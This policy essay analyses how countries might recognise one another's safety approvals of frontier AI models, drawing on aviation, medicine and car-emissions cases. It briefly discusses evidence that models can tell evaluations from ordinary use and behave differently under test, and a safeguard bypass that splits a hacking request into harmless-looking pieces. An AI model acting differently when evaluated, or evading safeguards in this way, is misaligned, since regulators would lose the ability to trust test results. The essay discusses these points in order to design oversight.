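Even before the crashes, an authority that recognised the American certificate could add requirements after its own review. Brazil's regulator reportedly required pilots to learn about MCAS when most pilots elsewhere had never heard of it. Authorities that relied on the American certificate had also kept the power to suspend it at home, and after the second crash China and the EU used that power before the FAA acted. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March.

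They then declined to rely on the FAA's judgement that Boeing had fixed the aircraft. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint review a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy. European and Canadian regulators examined the changes and made their own test flights. Both also wanted pilots to be able to silence a distracting stall warning set off by a faulty sensor. The FAA allowed the MAX back on 18 November 2020, Canada on 20 January 2021 and the EU a week later. Their separate checks therefore added about two months to an American review of twenty months. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Relations between China and the United States were poor at the time, so that delay may have had little to do with safety.

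### What delay costs

Delaying a good medicine by two months can kill people, whereas the same delay to a new airliner does little harm because airlines can fly older ones. People who die waiting for a good medicine are harder to count than the victims of a bad one.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to count both groups under the same 1992 law that gave the FDA its deadlines. They estimated that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew. If those figures are right, the gain was at least two and a half times the loss.

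This is compatible with Carpenter's finding. The deadlines could have led to some bad approvals in their final weeks and still have saved lives overall, because most of the drugs they sped up were useful. But the estimate leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, and it would be smaller if patients had good alternatives while they waited.

Thalidomide is the strongest example against automatic recognition with no right to refuse. Companies sold it as a sedative in more than 40 countries around 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking the American applicant for better evidence until doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 babies, very few of them in the United States. A rule obliging the FDA to accept the first foreign approval would have led to many more birth defects, even if it saved time on other drugs.

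### How far these cases apply to frontier models

| Product | Applicants | How quickly the product changes | Undoing an approval | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Hundreds of companies | The ingredients seldom change | Sales can stop quickly | Patients where the medicine is on sale |
| Medical devices | Thousands of companies | Frequent small changes | Removing an implant requires surgery | Patients where the device is on sale |
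| Cars | A few dozen large manufacturers | New designs every few years, software more often | Recalls are slow and incomplete | Mostly people where the car is driven |
| Airliners | Two dominant manufacturers | One design lasts decades, with new versions | Grounding takes days | People wherever the aircraft flies |
| Frontier models | A few developers | New models and updates within months | A hosted model can be switched off, but published weights cannot be recalled | People anywhere, including countries that refused the model |

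The competition for fees that Abraham and Lewis described depends on a steady stream of applicants. Frontier AI has so few developers that an authority could hardly fund itself from their fees, and the existing government institutes don't try to. The findings on deadlines probably apply better to AI, since officials who test models can run out of time just as drug reviewers do. If a recognition scheme gave an authority the 30 days that the American government has with a new model, and treated silence as approval, it would recreate the conditions in which the FDA seems to have made its worst decisions, and the authority would have far less evidence to review than the FDA did.

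The device study illustrates how long it might take to learn whether a scheme for frontier models works. Even with 309 products, Hwang and colleagues could only estimate that the EU-first devices carried between 1.4 and 6.2 times the risk. At its first-year rate, the British institute would need about 19 years to evaluate 309 models, and by then the early results would concern obsolete ones. Caution by buyers would also help less than it did with stents, because a model's misuse often harms people other than its customers.

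The emissions scandal may be the closest of the four cases to AI. Governments are attached to their frontier developers much as Germany and Italy are to their carmakers, and a rule that only the home authority may withdraw an approval would risk the same deadlock. AI models, like the cars, can also behave differently under test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could often tell a test from ordinary use. A model can do this without being programmed to, so an honest developer could have the problem without knowing it. Varying the tests unpredictably, as the Commission advised for cars in 2017, should help.

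The 737 MAX is the most relevant case for the idea of repeating only the tests that an update seems likely to affect. The FAA did something very similar with the MAX over almost five years, and engineers understood each part of the aircraft on its own. A developer may make as many changes to a model in a few months, and people understand far less about how those changes interact. Retesting the whole model after any substantial change would be safer, even if it uses up much of the time that recognition was supposed to save.

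Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX worked because airlines knew where every aircraft was. The aviation practice of accepting a foreign certificate while keeping the power to suspend it therefore looks suitable for hosted models, but not for models whose weights have been published, because nobody can track every copy.

Refusing another country's approval also works better in these four industries than it would for a frontier model. American women were safe from PIP's silicone implants because the FDA had not approved them, and the thalidomide on sale in Germany did not harm babies in Ohio. A frontier model can harm country C from abroad, so C has less to gain than the FDA did from refusing a careless approval, and more to gain from catching country A's mistake before the release.

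## Rules that discourage shopping for approvals

Developers benefit from shopping for approvals because they can choose their reviewer, keep quiet about failures, and enter several markets after one approval. A recognition scheme could change all three conditions. Most of the rules it would need already exist, mainly in EU law on medicines and AI products, but nobody appears to have applied them to the release of a frontier model.

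### Disclosing refusals and withdrawn applications

The chance that an approved model is unsafe depends heavily on how many authorities had already refused it. Suppose 10% of submitted models are unsafe, and every authority approves 90% of safe models and 5% of unsafe ones, with independent errors. Of 10,000 models, 1,000 are unsafe. The first authority approves 50 of those and 8,100 of the 9,000 safe ones, so a model it approves has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe.

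Now suppose that developers whose models fail try a second authority, and then a third. About 902 unsafe models and 90 safe ones fail twice. The third authority approves 45 of the unsafe models and 81 of the safe ones, so 36% of the models it approves are unsafe.

| Refusals before the approval | Models approved | Unsafe models among them | Chance that an approved model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
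| None | 8,150 | 50 | 0.6% |
| One | 858 | 48 | 5.5% |
| Two | 126 | 45 | 36% |

Models with an earlier refusal make up only 11% of these approvals but 65% of the unsafe models that are approved. A country that sees only the certificates has to treat every approved model as 1.6% likely to be unsafe. If it knew each model's history, it could immediately recognise the approvals of models with no earlier refusal and spend its testers' time on the other 11%.

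The 36% figure can hold even if the authorities' errors are not fully independent. If a shared test decided the outcome for half of all models, those models would get the same answer everywhere, so none could fail twice and then pass. Two refusals followed by an approval would be half as common but just as suspicious. The figure does depend on the authorities being equally strict. If the two that refused turn down almost everything, their refusals are much weaker evidence against the model.

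Disclosure makes a second application less valuable, because every country that might recognise the approval will know about the first. For frontier models, the members could keep a common register and open an entry when a developer applies. The entry would name the version and the planned form of release, and the authority would later add its decision and reasons. The entry would remain if the developer withdrew the application, so developers could not hide an expected refusal as European carmakers did.

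The EU AI Act has some rules that discourage shopping for approvals of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 45, a notified body that refuses, suspends, restricts or withdraws a certificate must tell the authority that supervises it and the other notified bodies. It need not tell the other bodies about certificates it has issued unless they ask. Annex VII also requires applicants to declare in writing that they have not lodged the same application with another notified body.

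Neither duty clearly covers an application that the company withdraws before a decision. A company could also change its product slightly and truthfully declare that the application is not the same. Someone also has to check the declarations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three civil-society groups complained, in an open letter to EU leaders, that the AI Act's most demanding obligations depend on what developers say about themselves. EU medicines law requires more. An applicant must give details of any refusal, inside or outside the EU, and the reasons for it, according to the text reproduced by EU Monitor.

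Authorities that compete for applicants are unlikely to disclose refusals unless the law requires it. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains why with a model in which sellers do not know how good their product is. They can apply to a strict certifier, which endorses only high quality, or to a lenient one, which also endorses low quality but rejects the very worst products. An ambitious seller tries the strict certifier first and moves down if it fails. No seller wants its failure made public, so a strict certifier that published refusals would lose applicants. Secrecy also helps a strict certifier that has little competition, because buyers who cannot tell which sellers failed the strict test suspect everyone with a lenient certificate, which makes the lenient certificate less valuable. Strict certifiers would not agree among themselves to publish refusals either.

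Compulsory disclosure never hurts sellers as a group in this model, but it can leave buyers with less information. Some sellers will go straight to the lenient certifier rather than risk a public failure, and buyers then can't distinguish high quality from low. A frontier developer with doubts about its AI model might likewise avoid the strictest authority, so disclosure needs a minimum standard for the authorities whose approvals count. The basic model assumes that certifiers never make mistakes, so it leaves out the main benefit of disclosure in the table, which comes from spotting unsafe AI models that pass by luck on a later attempt.

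Clients can escape a disclosure rule, as they have with credit ratings. Farhi and colleagues describe how a company that disliked its proposed rating could pay a "break-up fee", after which the agency might never publish the rating. Agencies also sold advice on the likely outcome, so a client could withdraw before it had a rating to disclose. A frontier developer could likewise ask an authority about its likely decision before formally applying.

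The register could cover these informal tests too, but developers might then stop offering early versions for testing, and the British institute depends on getting them. A reasonable compromise would be to keep early results confidential unless the developer later applies for approval anywhere in the scheme, and to add them to the file if it does.

Authorities might also copy one another's refusals. In the example, the first authority refuses 950 unsafe models and 900 safe ones, so a model it refuses is almost as likely to be safe as unsafe. Other authorities should therefore examine a refused model more closely rather than refuse it automatically.

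### A waiting period with a right to object

A waiting period gives other authorities time to read A's file before the model goes on sale in their countries. Recognition might take effect 30 days after A's approval unless another member objects.

Under Article 29 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), any country where a company has applied to sell a medicine can object to the reference country's report within the 90 days it has to approve it. The only permitted ground is a potential serious risk to public health, and the objecting country must send detailed reasons to the company and the other countries concerned. The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) treats such objections as exceptional.

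A coordination group of national authorities then has 60 days to agree, and must let the company present its case. If it can't agree, the reference country refers the dispute to the European Medicines Agency. A scientific committee there gives an opinion, and the European Commission makes a decision that binds the countries involved. Meanwhile, countries that accepted the report can authorise the medicine if the company asks, but the final decision still applies to them.

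A scheme for frontier models would need some changes. The right to object should extend to countries where the developer has not applied, because criminals can still use the model against those countries. The objector should name a serious risk that A's file does not address and attach evidence that another laboratory can reproduce. B's discovery that users can split a hacking request into harmless-looking pieces would qualify. No international agency could settle the dispute today, so the members might appoint testers from two uninvolved authorities and give them three weeks to repeat the disputed test.

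The waiting period alone does little to discourage a race. In the earlier example with five markets, A decides in month 3 and the other authorities in month 9. A 30-day wait delays recognition by a month whichever authority the developer uses, so A's six-month lead is still worth $600 million.

The threat of an objection has more effect. If an objection kept the model out of the other four markets for five months, the developer would lose $400 million. Persuading A to skip some tests and decide a month sooner would gain the developer $100 million. The developer would therefore lose money on average if skipping the tests made an objection more than 25 percentage points more likely.

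The threat of an objection works only if somebody reads the file. Each authority may assume that another one will, and a small authority may not have the staff, so 30 days without an objection could mean that nobody read it. The scheme could appoint one authority to read each file and publish its comments. Governments could also invent objections to protect their own developers. The duty to supply reproducible evidence would help prevent this, as would a rule that a country loses the right to object for a year after, say, three failed objections.

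If A's approval covers publication of the weights, willing countries could not go ahead while the dispute continues. An objection would have to stop publication in every member country, including A.

### Who reviews, who pays and how long it takes

The most direct way to prevent shopping is to stop developers from choosing their reviewer. A common office could receive every application and choose the lead authority by lot from those able to do the work. Under EU law, the central procedure for medicines works similarly, with the scientific committee appointing the member who leads each assessment.

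Suppose that four of five authorities approve 5% of unsafe models and the fifth approves 10%. If developers all choose the careless authority, 10% of unsafe models get through. If the office assigns each model to an authority by lot, the average falls to 6%. The careless authority can also no longer attract extra work by being quick, so it has less reason to stay careless.

Rotation would be easier to manipulate than a lottery, because a developer that knew whose turn came next could time its application. A developer could also manipulate a lottery if it were allowed to withdraw and draw again, so the first draw should remain binding for that version of the model and its close successors.

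The larger difficulty is that very few authorities can test a frontier model. Choosing at random between two or three would still help, but the United States would be very unlikely to let a randomly chosen foreign authority lead the review of an unreleased American model. The members could let the home country's authority take part and choose a second authority at random to work with it.

Pooling fees would remove a different incentive, the fee an authority earns from each application it attracts. Developers would pay a standard fee into a common fund, which would cover authorities' staff and equipment instead of paying them per application. Pooling could still fail because fees are only part of what an authority's country gains from an approval. In the earlier example, $100 million in fees and investment left A $50 million better off for approving a doubtful model. If $20 million of that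 $100 million came from fees, and A kept only a fifth of those fees, A would still gain $34 million from the approval.

Farhi and colleagues give another reason to expect little from pooling alone. In their model, certifiers hide rejections because sellers choose their certifier, and would do so even if someone else paid. In an extension, some certifiers decide faster but make more mistakes. Stronger competition encourages this haste when certifiers want the largest share of applicants, but discourages it when they want profit. An authority with a guaranteed income may still want many applicants to gain influence, so pooling could leave in place the kind of competition that encourages haste. Competition for applicants matters much less if a lottery assigns the reviewers.

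A minimum review time would make a quick decision less valuable. The scheme might have a rule that no approval counts abroad until six months after the developer first applied. In the five-market example, this would reduce the value of A's lead from $600 million to $360 million. A nine-month minimum would reduce it to $120 million, which is what A's speed is worth without any recognition. But the other four markets would then open no earlier than if they had done their own reviews.

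Time is also a poor measure of work, since an authority could finish its tests in one month and leave the file untouched for five. A long minimum review period would also delay the clearest cases, which tended to be the safest among the FDA's approvals. A better rule would require a list of tests, a minimum number of hours of expert attack on the safeguards, and a signed statement from the testers that they had enough time. A short minimum of perhaps six weeks could still protect reviewers from a minister who wanted a decision within days.

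### Peer review of authorities

An authority has less reason to be careless if other authorities will inspect its work and can end the automatic recognition of its approvals. Foreign experts could visit every two years, read a sample of files and interview the testers. They could also test the authority by giving it a model in which they had planted flaws.

Planting flaws in test models would help show which authorities are careful, because real disasters are too rare to show this. If reviewers planted 200 flaws, an authority that misses 5% of flaws would miss about 10, and one that misses 10% would miss about 20. If each flaw is missed independently of the others, the less careful authority would score better only about 2% of the time. But the results would be misleading if an authority could recognise the test models and took more care with them, or if the planted flaws were easier to find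 than real ones.

EU law on AI assessors relies more on investigating suspected problems than on regular inspection. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 37 Challenge to the Competence of Notified Bodies*, the European Commission investigates when there are reasons to doubt an assessor's competence. If an assessor fails in its duties, the national authority that supervises it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation, depending on how serious the failure is (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 36*). A recognition scheme could apply the same scale of penalties to the authorities that approve models. It should also include routine inspections, because a careless authority may not arouse suspicion until a model it approved causes harm.

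Peer reviewers may be too lenient with colleagues who will inspect them next year, or unfair to a rival country. A mixed team that publishes its reports would be safer than a visit by a single neighbour.

Canada has proposed an international body that might organise these reviews. In September 2026 its prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a "technology stability board" for AI, similar to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. The Financial Stability Board's members already submit to peer reviews, so a similar body would suit the task. However, public descriptions of the Canadian proposal do not seem to mention peer review, and they differ on what the board would do. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said it would evaluate models before release (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).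 In November Carney described a more modest minimum of developing monitoring methods and sharing lessons about responding to incidents (NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*).

A board would be better placed to judge testing authorities if it only monitored them and made recommendations. If it also tested models, it would compete with them for staff and prestige, which would make it a poor judge. A monitoring board could publish its findings on each authority, and the recognition treaty could attach consequences to those findings, for example by letting members refuse the approvals of any authority that received a bad report.

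As of early December 2026, the board did not exist. On 3 December Solomon said that Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly", but he did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the body was confirmed (Global News, 2026). In September, Canada, Germany, Norway and 17 other countries had urged UN members to explore an institution of this general kind, which could set standards and enable verification. The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The open letter to EU leaders named the Canadian board and asked them to back it.

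Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 that would include assessment of AI companies by independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The governor of the Bank of England has also called for more international cooperation in testing new models (Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026)).

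Neither plan would let foreign inspectors read a classified American review. A board without the United States could inspect its members' institutes but not the US government, which has recently insisted on seeing American models first.

### Liability for careless approval

Liability would make the approving country pay for some of the harm its mistakes cause in other countries. Making it pay for all of that harm would be the simplest rule, but an excessive one.

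Suppose a model would bring each of the five countries $150 million in benefits and $100 million in expected losses, and that A would gain another $100 million by approving it. Together the five countries would gain a net $350 million. But if A had to cover everyone's losses, it would expect to pay $500 million and gain only $250 million. It would refuse a model that all five should want, because it would pay for the harm in other countries without sharing in their benefits.

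A better rule would make A liable only if it skipped tests that the members had agreed on. A careful authority will sometimes approve an unsafe model through bad luck, and it shouldn't be liable for that. But this rule works only if the duties are specific, as the court ruling on PIP's implants showed. An authority might also run every agreed test and ignore a danger that none of them covers.

Proving the connection would be hard too. C would have to show that the attackers used the model A approved, that the missing test would have revealed the ability they used, and that they could not have carried out the attack with another model. A $10 billion loss would also far exceed any testing institute's budget, so A's government would have to guarantee payment. No government appears to have accepted such liability for an AI approval.

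Liability is more realistic for licensed private reviewers than for public authorities. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability. Insurers have a reason to check a reviewer's methods and charge careless reviewers higher premiums. For public authorities, losing automatic recognition of their approvals is probably a more credible penalty than having to pay damages.

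### Suspension and revocation

A country that can suspend its recognition of an approval is at less risk from a careless authority, and a developer gains less from an approval that other countries may soon suspend. The emissions scandal showed why the authority that gave the approval must not be the only one with this power. It remains an open question whether one country's suspension should also bind the others.

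If a suspension in jurisdiction B never applies in jurisdiction A, a flaw that B discovers can keep causing harm from A, including to people in B. Applying every suspension everywhere lets the most cautious authority decide for everybody, and it also makes wrongful suspensions more likely in each jurisdiction. If each of five authorities independently has a 3% chance of wrongly suspending a safe model in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%.

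The European Union's urgent procedure for medicines lets a country suspend a medicine on its own territory at once, before there is a common decision, but the country must tell the others why. A common safety committee then has 60 days to make a recommendation. It can hold a public hearing, although a company may ask to present confidential data in private. The European Medicines Agency also checks whether other medicines in the same class have the same problem.

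For hosted frontier models, a suspension by one authority could bind all members for 14 days and then lapse unless a majority confirmed it. In the five-market example, a 14-day stop would cost the developer almost $50 million. An attack that cost each of the five countries $10 billion would cost a thousand times as much, so the stop would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing that attack. This calculation leaves out customers' losses, which could be substantial for a hospital that relied on the model to find flaws in its own software.

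A government could use even a 14-day stop to help a domestic developer, for instance in the week when both companies launched a new model. Several rules would make that harder:

- The suspending authority has to publish its reasons within one working day and give the other members its evidence.
- It has to run the same test on comparable models from its own developers. If they share the flaw, it must suspend them too.
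- It may not suspend the same model again without new evidence.
- The developer can appeal. Springflod's *Article 44 Certificates* shows that the AI Act already requires reasons and an appeal procedure for the decisions of notified bodies.

The duty to test domestic models is probably the most useful of these, because a method that bypasses one company's safeguards often works on its rivals' models too. The duty would fail if the domestic developer had no comparable model, or if the authority tested that developer's model less thoroughly.

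Revocation is permanent, and its effect in other countries should depend on the reason for it. If country A revokes its approval because the model is dangerous, other countries no longer have a basis for recognising that approval and should stop doing so, unless they have done a full review of their own. If A revokes it because the developer has stopped paying fees or left the country, the safety finding is unaffected and other countries can keep the model in use.

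Once people are using a hosted model, an authority often has better choices than shutting it down. It could order the developer to remove one tool, offer the model only to vetted customers, or return to the previous approved version. Like a shutdown, these measures limit further misuse but cannot undo harm already done.

If a model's weights have been published, suspending its approval cannot remove existing copies, but it can bar companies in the member countries from selling or hosting the model. Suspension can also serve as a warning to hospitals and software makers about what attackers can now do, which may be its most useful effect.

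### The cost in time

An obvious objection is that each safeguard seems to reduce the time and testers that recognition was meant to save. The waiting periods used for medicines would cancel nearly all of the time saved. An objection on day 90 followed by 60 days of negotiation would take five months, and recognition saves each of the other four markets only six.

Much depends on which rule the members choose. The table uses the same five-market example.

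| Rule | When the other four markets open | What A's speed is worth to a developer that chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| No recognition | Month 9 | $120 million |
| Automatic recognition | Month 3 | $600 million |
| 30-day waiting period, no objection | Month 4 | $600 million |
| Six-month minimum before recognition | Month 6 | $360 million |
| Nine-month minimum before recognition | Month 9 | $120 million |
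| Lead authority drawn by lot | Month 7.8 on average | Nothing, because the developer cannot choose |

The table omits a register of refusals, pooled fees and peer reviews because they add almost no time to a review, so the objection barely applies to them. It applies somewhat to the waiting period, which uses up one of the six months saved, and strongly to long minimum review times.

Under the lottery, A's own market also opens in month 7.8 on average. The average across the five markets without recognition is also 7.8 months, so the lottery saves no time in this example. Automatic recognition saves time only because every developer goes to the fastest authority, which also causes the race.

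But the lottery does eliminate four of the five reviews. If the slower authorities spend most of their nine months working through a queue, reviewing a fifth as many models could make them much faster without lowering their standards. If they are slow because they have too few people who can test a frontier model, a shorter queue will help less, and the members would do better to lend one another testers.
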